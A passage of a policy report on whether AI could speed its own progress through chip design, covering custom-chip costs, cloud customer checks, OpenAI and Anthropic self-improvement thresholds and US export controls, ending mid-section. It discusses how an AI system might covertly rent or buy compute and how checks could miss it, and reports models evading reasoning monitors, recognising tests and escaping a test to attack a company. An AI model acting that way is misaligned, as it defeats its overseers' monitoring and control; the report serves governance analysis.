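A custom ASIC makes financial sense only in very large numbers. Sequoia Capital puts the low end of the cost of a 3-nanometre design at $600 million. That adds $600,000 to the cost of each chip if the owner makes 1,000 of them, which is 20 times the assumed price of an off-the-shelf accelerator, but only about $4,200 if it makes 143,000, the number of Jalapeños that would fill a 100-megawatt site. If each custom chip saved its owner $10,000 compared with a bought one, the owner would need 60,000 of them to recover the design cost.

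AI could lower this cost. Sequoia estimates that human labour accounts for half or more of it, so a system that did all the design work itself might reduce the total to about $300 million. It would still have to license design software, pay for production and secure a place in TSMC's manufacturing plans.

These contracts require a company with a bank account and people who can sign on its behalf. The foundry would want to know who the customer was and whether it could pay, and US export rules give the foundry further reasons to check. An AI system is therefore far more likely to benefit from a custom chip that its developer orders anyway than from one the system orders in secret.

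Taking over a fab would be harder still, since the system would also need the fab's staff and suppliers to cooperate.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Renting is the easiest way for an AI system to obtain computing power for itself, so cloud providers are the best place to look for a system doing this. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules, and several people have proposed similar duties for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power.

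In the United States, the idea began as a response to foreign hackers. An executive order of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added that providers should report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The order provisionally applied this to training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

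The Commerce Department published a draft covering both duties in January 2024. It would have required providers to collect and update details such as a customer's name, address and means of payment. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. American providers must already refuse customers on US sanctions lists, which gives them a reason to check names. But a sanctions check only compares customers with those lists, and a previously unknown AI system would not be on them.

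Even the full draft would have missed most of the cases described here. It applied to foreign customers, so it would not have covered an account in an American's name. Its reporting duty covered training, but a replicating system would mainly run a finished model. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was also very high. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, reaching it would take 100,000 chips about a month, or 400 chips about 20 years.

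An identity check confirms who opened an account, but a real person might open one for an AI system, either knowingly or after being deceived. Somebody else might also take over an account after its owner has passed every check. Checks would not cover hardware that the system owned or chips in its developer's own data centres, and a provider in another country might not perform them. AISI's benchmark already includes tasks involving identity checks for financial services, so regulators can't assume that AI systems will always fail them.

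Providers can also see, without reading a customer's data, how many chips an account uses, for how long, and how it pays. A new account that spent all its income on more servers every month would look unusual, although a fast-growing start-up might look much the same. Such monitoring works better for large users than for small ones. A provider would find it hard to pick out one eight-chip server among many thousands, but anyone renting enough chips to train a leading model would be among its largest customers, and the provider's staff would almost certainly know them by name.

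## OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for AI self-improvement

When an AI system runs on its developer's own chips, cloud providers can't see what it does, and the main check is the developer's safety policy. The policy sets capability levels and lists what the company will do when a model reaches one. OpenAI and Anthropic both have levels for AI that speeds up AI research. These levels are best suited to software improvements, and a model could greatly improve a company's chips without reaching any of them.

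### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines self-improvement as the ability of an AI system to accelerate AI research, which includes making itself more capable. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" for every OpenAI researcher would have helped in 2024.

OpenAI's Critical level means fully automated AI research, and a model reaches it by showing either of two signs. The early sign is being "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The late sign is producing new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024, for several months. OpenAI gives the example of the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at that pace.

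At the High threshold, OpenAI promises stronger security controls. At the Critical threshold, it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level, so the halt could be short. The framework has the same rule for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it would release Astra, which it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, but would at first let only a group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

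OpenAI would class a system renting or stealing servers for itself under a separate category, autonomous replication and adaptation. OpenAI studies this ability but has set no threshold for it. If a model hacked into computers to gain servers, its hacking skills would count under cybersecurity instead.

These definitions date from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, but in November the company was still rating its models High or Critical.

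### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's levels are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 2025 version, a model reached the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. It reached the higher one if it could make the effective compute used to train the world's best model grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated the average growth at about 35-fold per year, so the threshold was:

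35 × 35 = 1,225, or roughly a 1,000-fold increase in one year

Anthropic promised tighter security at both levels, along with a written case explaining how a model with the wrong goals might cause harm and what the company had done to prevent it. It has since rewritten the policy. In May 2026 the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël, in *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, described Anthropic's threshold as a doubling of the pace, compared with OpenAI's factor of five.

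### A chip that is twice as efficient

Suppose a model leaves every algorithm unchanged but redesigns a company's next chip to do twice as much work per watt. If the company has a fixed supply of electricity and replaces all its chips, its compute doubles. If the new chips get only a fifth of the power, the total rises by just 20%, since 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Even in the better case, the gain would not clearly reach any of the levels:

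| Level | Would the chip count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Unclear | No rule for comparing extra compute with an assistant |
| OpenAI, Critical (superhuman scientist) | No | People still do much of the AI research |
| OpenAI, Critical (five times the pace) | No | The gain is too small, though a larger one might count |
| Anthropic 2025, entry-level researcher | No | The model has not replaced a researcher |
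| Anthropic 2025, doubled pace | Only in part | Effective compute includes hardware, but the gain is too small |

A model could in principle show OpenAI's late sign of Critical capability by improving hardware, because the definition requires the model to cause the improvement but doesn't specify how. In the o1 example, a generation would take four weeks instead of about 20. If researchers had spent all 20 weeks waiting for computations, doubling the compute would cut the time to ten weeks, and a fivefold increase would cut it to four. That would be enough for one generation, but probably not for several months of them, since each generation usually needs more compute than the last.

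It's also unclear whether the four weeks allowed for producing a generation of models include the time spent developing a new chip. Jalapeño took 15 months from the first RTL code to the first chips, so no new chip could help meet that limit if development time counts. A very good chip could help if the four weeks start once the chips are running.

Anthropic's 2025 measure would at least reflect the gain. If effective compute would otherwise have grown 35-fold that year, the better chips would make it 70-fold, still far short of 1,000-fold. But buying twice as many chips would have the same effect, so Anthropic would still have to work out how much of the growth its model had caused.

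A general-purpose model that could double a chip's efficiency would probably also be an excellent programmer, and would reach OpenAI's High threshold for that reason. The gap matters more for specialised systems such as AlphaChip, which can't write code or plan an experiment. Even a vastly better version wouldn't resemble an assistant or a scientist.

### How the companies rated their latest models

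In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was the first publicly available OpenAI model to reach High, while GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes both GPT-6.2 ratings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

The new rating made little formal difference. A High rating for self-improvement requires High-standard security, which OpenAI already had to provide because of the model's cybersecurity rating. OpenAI did increase its monitoring, though Mowshowitz doubts the measures would be enough in a serious case.

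OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. A model that recognises tests could deliberately underperform on them. Under the Preparedness Framework, evaluators should in that case find a way around the problem or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

OpenAI measured chip design the same month, in its tests on the two RISC-V cores, but it published the results as part of its hardware work and did not connect them with the Preparedness Framework. It did not say what score would make an AI chip designer count as High or Critical.

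Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that Claude can't yet design and develop its own successor without people. The company's measures cover coding, experiments and research decisions. In one test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speed-up in April, whereas a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The task resembles optimising a chip, except that Claude can change only the software.

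In March, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much AI helped them. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, although Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If an excellent assistant roughly doubles a researcher's output, those employees already believed AI helped them more than OpenAI's High level requires. But overall AI progress did not necessarily speed up fourfold, because experiments also need compute.

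### Criticism of OpenAI's Critical level

Charbel-Raphaël's main objection is that the late sign comes far too late. He estimates that about three years' worth of progress could build up before OpenAI had to act. For example, seven months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 35 months' worth of progress, compared with 14 months' worth at twice the 2024 pace.

The early sign is supposed to prevent this, since a superhuman research scientist would count as Critical before anyone had measured several months of faster progress. But this works only if OpenAI can recognise such a system, and the definition doesn't include a test for one. Charbel-Raphaël also complains that OpenAI doesn't define a generation of models, explain how to compare one release with another, or say how long "several months" is.

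He also objects that OpenAI judges itself. He says self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without external evaluators. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network raised a similar concern about cybersecurity, after an OpenAI model had escaped from a test and attacked another company. He said that if that was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

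In OpenAI's favour, it has since given its own models ratings that could hurt its business, including High for self-improvement. Mowshowitz praised it for admitting this. But a company that honestly rates a model High may still find it harder to declare one Critical, because it would then have to stop development.

Charbel-Raphaël proposes that developers halt when an independent body judges that a model's time horizon has passed two months. METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, which was close to the longest it could measure. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimates, it would take about a year and a half to get from 16 hours to 330, and METR would need much longer tasks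 before then. The proposal is easier to check than OpenAI's definition, but running a model on better chips wouldn't change its time horizon if its answers stayed the same.

OpenAI has since suggested another measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, want AI developers to agree on capability limits. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before a model could pass a limit. The limits would be based on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

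perplexity = 1 ÷ geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens

If a model gives the two actual tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the tokens better.

Perplexity would reflect a hardware gain if the company used its new chips to train a better model, but not if it used them to run more copies of the model or let it reason for longer. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

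### What companies could report

Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring AI companies to report on the automation of their research. They write that existing rules either don't properly cover AI systems that companies use internally or don't specify what to report. Chan's co-authors include OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, so the idea has some support inside both companies.

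Their list includes the share of research contributions that AI makes and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. These figures could show that an intelligence explosion has begun. To estimate how likely one is, governments would also need to know how companies divide their research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. If a company put most of its compute into AI researchers and their work still didn't speed up, experiments might be the bottleneck.

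Companies would also report to government bodies or outside auditors on how they decide to use a model more widely in their own research, who supervises it, and what has gone wrong. Chan and colleagues also suggest having independent evaluators test models before internal use, or work inside companies permanently. They think the strictest rules make most sense for companies whose models are best at AI research, but warn that governments could abuse stronger powers, for example by slowing every company except a favourite.

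OpenAI's proposal leaves more to individual governments. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes international standards with shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, conditions that would trigger immediate human review, and rules for reporting incidents. Each country would decide whether to make the standards law. OpenAI does not want them to become a licensing system or mandatory approval of models before release.

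Chan and colleagues concentrate on software and mention chip design only in a note. Their measure of algorithmic efficiency would miss the chip in the earlier example, since its algorithms are unchanged. Hardware indicators could fill this gap. The following are illustrations and not proposals from these sources:

- the share of circuit changes in a finished design that AI wrote
- the improvement in work per watt that came from those changes
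- the time from specification to tape-out
- the share of a company's compute that comes from chips designed largely by AI

The share of accepted changes written by AI would mislead on its own, because AI might write 900 of 1,000 changes and save 2% of the chip's area, while a single decision by an architect saved 20%. Time to tape-out should also be measured from a fixed starting point, as the differing figures for Jalapeño show. An auditor could compare models more cleanly by giving each new one the same older circuit and the same token budget, much as OpenAI did with its two processors.

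Hardware indicators would give earlier warning than software ones, because a new chip still has to be manufactured. A government that learned of Jalapeño's tape-out in November 2025 would have had more than a year to prepare before larger production began.

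## United States controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment

The United States government restricts who can buy advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It introduced these export controls mainly to limit China's military power, and its stated aims did not include slowing AI self-improvement. But the controls are the strongest measures any government has taken on AI hardware, and they show which steps between chip design and the data centre a government can restrict in practice.

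### Why governments act on chips

AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it has four properties. It is detectable, since training a leading model takes thousands of chips in data centres that are hard to hide. It is excludable, since whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated in very few companies. Algorithms are much harder to control because anyone can easily copy a published one. For example, the American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

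Custom chips and AI-assisted design affect each property differently. Detectability falls a little, because more efficient chips can do the same work at a smaller site. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-OSS, Jalapeño did 1.9 times as much work per rated watt as Nvidia's GB200, so work that needs 100 megawatts of GB200s would need about 53 megawatts of Jalapeños, which is still enough to power tens of thousands of homes. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of 100 megawatts or more existed in 2023, which is few enough to inspect. They caution that owners could hide some sites underground or inside other industrial buildings, and that finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are computing.

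Custom chips change who can deny a company AI hardware. A GPU seller can refuse a customer, but OpenAI owns the design of its Jalapeño chip and needs no chip designer's permission to order more. People can also copy a chip's design files as easily as an algorithm. If an AI system can turn a written specification into RTL code (a description of the chip's logic), as Architect Labs says its system does, a buyer doesn't need to steal the files. The buyer still needs a foundry to make the chips, though, so a government can block the buyer by restricting what the foundry makes.

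Custom chips are as easy to count as GPUs, but harder to compare. Operations per second is a fair measure for GPUs because they can all run the same programs. Some custom chips, such as those from Taalas, are built to run a single model, so their speed ratings aren't directly comparable with those of GPUs.

The largest change is the growing number of chip designers. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the data-centre GPU market above 90%. Google, Amazon and OpenAI now have their own chips, and *AI with Authority* showed that one person with AI agents can get a small design to tape-out. However, nearly all advanced designs still go to TSMC, which depends on ASML's machines. Controls are therefore better placed on foundries than on chip companies. This would change if somebody could make AI chips without enormous fabs, but Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers that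 unlikely in the near term because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

### How fixed thresholds lose their effect

Because compute is measurable, lawmakers often write compute thresholds into their rules. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The threshold stays the same while developers learn to train more capable models with less compute.

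*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two rates for this. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold per year, and better chips give about 1.3 times as many operations per dollar. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take:

10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ operations

That is far below the threshold, although the model is just as capable. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from threefold to 60-fold per year. At 60-fold, the figure would fall to about 1.7 × 10²³ in one year.

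Better chips make each operation cheaper, so more people can afford a given training run, but they don't reduce the number of operations it takes. If better algorithms cut the cost of training a model of fixed ability by a factor of 3 each year and better hardware cuts it by 1.3, the cost falls by a factor of (3 × 1.3)³ ≈ 59 in three years, and a $100 million model becomes a $1.7 million one. Algorithms account for a factor of 27 and hardware for only 2.2. If AI made chips improve twice as fast, the hardware factor would rise to about 4.8, still much less than the 27 from algorithms.

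A fixed compute threshold still covers the largest companies, whose training runs exceed it by a growing margin, but it misses smaller or hidden developers who can match earlier leading models with modest equipment. In Barnett's extreme case, one consumer GPU would be enough to train a dangerous model, and controls on compute would no longer be feasible.

Legal thresholds also don't cover what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules and finds that none imposes an obligation on inference. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), developers can get around a training threshold by letting a model reason for longer, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, or fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Jalapeño only does inference, so OpenAI could use it to run more copies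 of its models and let them reason for longer without bringing any of them closer to a training threshold.

### Performance limits on chips

American export controls mostly apply to hardware, so they don't depend on the resources used to train a model. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs them. It can require an exporter to get a licence instead of banning a sale outright, and it decides how readily to grant one.

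| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for advanced chips and many chipmaking tools going to China |
| October 2023 | New performance limits; more countries covered |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more equipment |
| January 2025 | Stricter checks by foundries |
| May–July 2025 | Licences required for design software, then no longer required |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case decisions on Nvidia's H200 and similar chips |
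| November 2026 | Interim rule on renting restricted chips abroad |

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 990 × 16 = 15,840. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so its TPP is the same. Switching to less precise arithmetic therefore doesn't by itself move a chip above or below the limit.

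Chip designers have adapted to every version of the limits. The 2022 rule covered chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which matched the restricted A100's arithmetic speed but had slower connections. In 2023 the bureau removed connection speed from the test and added a limit on TPP per square millimetre, so that buyers couldn't get the same computing power from many small, dense chips. Nvidia then made the H20, which had a TPP of only about 2,400 but could read memory faster than the A100. This made it good at inference, for the same reason that Jalapeño is.

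AI could make such adaptation easier. TPP measures a chip's peak speed, not how much of that speed a model can use. If an AI system found an architecture that raised typical use from 30% to 60% of peak, a chip just below the limit would do twice as much useful work with the same TPP.

### How the rules reach factories abroad

TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, where American export law would not normally apply. The United States' foreign direct product rules extend that law to some foreign-made goods if American technology or software went directly into making them, or if the factory's main equipment was made with such technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that producing a chip above the limits is extremely difficult without American technology, software or tools.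 In practice, the rules therefore cover every leading foundry.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the 2023 changes require a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Selling the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore requires a licence.

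Controls on equipment are meant to stop China from making equivalent chips itself. The December 2024 rule added more types of machine and new foreign direct product rules (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). It also restricted HBM. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, so Chinese fabs have to use older lithography machines and expose the finest layers several times, which Sastry and colleagues note is significantly less efficient.

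Design software is the only part of these controls that directly affects chip design, the stage where AI has helped most. Since 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send China software for designing the newest type of transistor. In May 2025 the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which dominate the design software market, that they needed licences for sales to China in general. It withdrew this requirement in early July as part of a trade agreement under which China eased its limits on rare earth exports.

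The restriction lasted about six weeks, too short to show the effects of a longer one. Chinese engineers could keep using software they had already installed, at least until their licences expired. A longer ban would probably also hold back AI-assisted design, which relies on feedback from EDA tools. Open-source tools such as Yosys, which OpenAI used to score its tests, could replace some of that feedback, but they lack the detailed data on a foundry's newest processes that engineers need before tape-out.

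### TSMC's chips in Huawei's accelerators

The main weakness of performance limits is that they depend on the foundry knowing what it is making, as a case in 2024 showed. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has been on the American Entity List since 2019, so exporters need a licence to supply it. TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips in 2020. In October 2024, however, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die made by TSMC.

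TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, later reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million such dies this way. Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, combines two dies in one package, so this supply was enough for about a million chips.

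The bureau had tried to prevent this by requiring foundries to investigate any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful chip. Contracts sometimes prevented foundries from examining a customer's design files, and a chip's speed can be difficult to work out even with the files.

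The January 2025 rule therefore reverses the burden of proof. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains that it applies to companies that create the circuits on a wafer and to those that package and test chips for others. For logic chips made with 16-nanometre or newer technology, these companies must presume that the chip is a restricted AI accelerator and needs a licence to go to any country. They can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

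- The bureau has approved the chip's designer, or the designer meets the rule's conditions for authorisation, such as having its headquarters in a trusted country.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and Macau, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company approved by the bureau confirms the transistor count.

The rule relies on facts a manufacturer can check for itself. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can count transistors much more reliably than it can predict performance. AI can't easily get around the rule. The largest overall saving OpenAI estimated for Jalapeño's matrix unit was 10%. Even if every circuit in a chip shrank by that much, a design with 33 billion transistors would only just fall to the limit.

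However, the rule depends on foundries and officials vetting chip designers, and AI could greatly increase their number. Big companies are easy to clear, and the bureau's first approved list included Nvidia and Broadcom, OpenAI's partner on Jalapeño. Newer customers require more checking and reporting. Designing a chip used to take enough effort to be some evidence that a customer was genuine, but a front company can now use AI to produce a convincing design without employing many engineers.

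### Sales of the H200 to China

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, then one generation behind its best chips, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau had previously refused such licences by default. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

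The limit on memory speed closes the gap that had allowed sales of the H20. Jalapeño reads about 15,400 gigabytes per second, so it would fail this test whatever its TPP. The policy also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it, so Jalapeño would fail that condition too, and a company can't design a special chip for China and sell it under this rule.

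Exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from chips for American customers. They can ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as they ship to customers in the United States. The buyer must check who uses the chips, including anyone who rents them remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government also imposed a 25% tariff on chips in the same performance range, with exemptions for those used in American data centres. Chips bound for China pass through the United States, so the tariff in effect gives the government a share of those sales.

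Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in its announcement that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". The hope is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them and have less reason to support Huawei. But the sales would also give Chinese companies a great deal of compute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. The H200 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same as the chips in the imaginary training run at the start of this report. Tencent's allocation alone could therefore perform about 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, one and a half times as many as that run in the same period.

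So far the policy has produced little of the benefit or the harm. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The Chinese government seems to be part of the reason. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, had already reported in January that White House adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" the H200.

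Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in data centres in other countries. The bureau had long held that remote access alone is not an export. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address this loophole. The rule shows that officials no longer consider it enough to control where a chip is located, since someone can train a model on it remotely.

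### The AI Overwatch and Match Acts

Congress wants to write stricter limits into law, so that an administration can't relax them as easily as it did for the H200. It has added several chip bills to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed its own version of the defence bill. Negotiators then had to agree on a single text.

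The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and includes provisions against remote access. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that permanently bans the most advanced chips, while Eastland, reporting for Bloomberg in early December, says the ban would last at least 18 months. The length matters because chips improve so quickly. Blackwell was already a generation behind Nvidia's best chips in 2026, and after 18 months it will probably be two behind.

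Under the Match Act, American officials would first negotiate shared controls on chipmaking equipment with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan. If that failed, the administration would impose American rules on those countries' companies. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing certain machines in China, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Eastland reports that negotiators have softened the ban to a requirement that companies get American permission to service the machines. This is a real concession because fabs depend heavily on ASML's technicians.

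The Dutch government still objects to the act, calling its reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). According to *ASML Aktie* (2026), from the German investor site aktiencheck, a Dutch minister also complained that the United States was still allowing very advanced AI chips to go to China while demanding more restraint from its allies. The complaint had some merit while H200 sales were permitted, and passing both acts together would partly address it.

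As of 4 December 2026, neither act was law. Eastland reported that day that the last of the committee leaders involved had agreed to include both in the defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which covers location checks. But negotiators had not yet released the bill's final text, and Congress had not voted on it. A vote was expected in mid-December, according to *ASML Aktie*.

The measure has a good chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump needs the bill's military spending too much to veto it. However, lawmakers dropped a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the previous year's bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White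 House support.

### Have the controls slowed China?

The best evidence that the controls work is how few AI chips China can make. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts Huawei's production capacity at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and projects 2.2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period. For example, if it rose by a quarter while Nvidia's tripled, Huawei's share would fall to 2.2%. But Huawei would have grown much faster if it had been able to use TSMC's newest processes or buy EUV machines. The founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said in 2024 that money had never been his problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

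The effect on Chinese models is much smaller. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, and that Chinese companies responded with permitted chips, more efficient models and better software. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, two of the three models OpenAI tested Jalapeño on, come from Chinese companies. Because their developers released the parameters, others can study and copy the methods that make them efficient. The controls may therefore have sped up the algorithmic progress that weakens compute thresholds everywhere. Nobody knows by how much, since companies with plenty of chips also have good reason to save compute.

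A shortage of chips matters more for self-improvement than for making one good model, because compute limits how many AI researchers can run and what experiments they can do. A Chinese company that matched OpenAI's best model with a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers as OpenAI. On this reasoning, the controls would have a larger effect once research is automated than they have had so far.

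Smuggling reduces that effect. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, and that Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List only in November 2026. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) blames inefficient enforcement methods and too few resources. Barnett warns that smuggled chips also leave no formal records, so a future agreement to limit AI training would have to deal with hardware that nobody can find.

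The most serious objection is that controls encourage China to build its own supply chain. The controls work only because few companies can make advanced chips and equipment. Each restriction gives Chinese buyers another reason to pay for domestic alternatives, even if those are worse at first. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* concludes that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run, and finds little evidence that the performance gap will last.

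How much this counts against the controls depends on the timescale. Even TSMC needs years to bring a new process to high volume, so China is unlikely to catch up quickly. If AI automates research within a few years, a ten-year delay would cover the most important period, and China's eventual independence would matter less. If progress is slower, the United States might use up its influence over the supply chain before that influence is most needed. China also had strong reasons to build its own industry before 2022, so the controls can't be responsible for all of its effort.

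### What the controls don't reach

These controls do not stop an American developer from using its own AI to improve its own chips. Suppose OpenAI's models design a successor to Jalapeño that is ten times as efficient, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and OpenAI installs it in Texas. No controlled chip goes to China or a Chinese company. Broadcom is an approved designer, so the foundry rule is easy to satisfy. The chip tariff exempts imports for American data centres. OpenAI would need a licence only to put the chips in certain other countries.

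The controls may help American AI developers such as OpenAI and Google. Under the January 2026 rule, exporters have to show that H200 sales to China won't take foundry capacity away from American customers. Any TSMC wafers or high-bandwidth memory that Chinese companies can't buy are available to others, so in a shortage American developers can get more chips. If self-improvement through hardware is possible, the controls make it more likely to happen first in the United States but do little to slow it there.

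The government has also applied export law to AI models. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a January 2025 framework that restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The government later rescinded the framework but kept the legal powers behind it. It then required Anthropic, by letter, to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. This control is much tighter than any on chips, but it too concerns who receives the technology, so Anthropic would not need an export licence for its American employees to design a chip with Mythos.

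The United States has no limit on training compute like the one Barnett describes, which would at least apply to domestic companies. Under his plan, governments would ban training runs above a certain number of operations and restrict research that makes the limit less effective. A company with better chips could reach the limit sooner and more cheaply but couldn't legally exceed it. It could still use the chips to run permitted models, including models that design more chips.

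Congress is considering a milder measure. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. The report describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping to build new models with little human involvement. Depending on its final wording, the bill might not cover an AI that designed only the chips for those models.

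## Tracking chips and limiting their production

Export controls depend on officials knowing where chips go after a sale, and often they don't. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to provide a way to check where their chips are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, has drafted a much stricter international agreement that would also monitor chip factories and restrict research on better chips.

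### What the Chip Security Act would require

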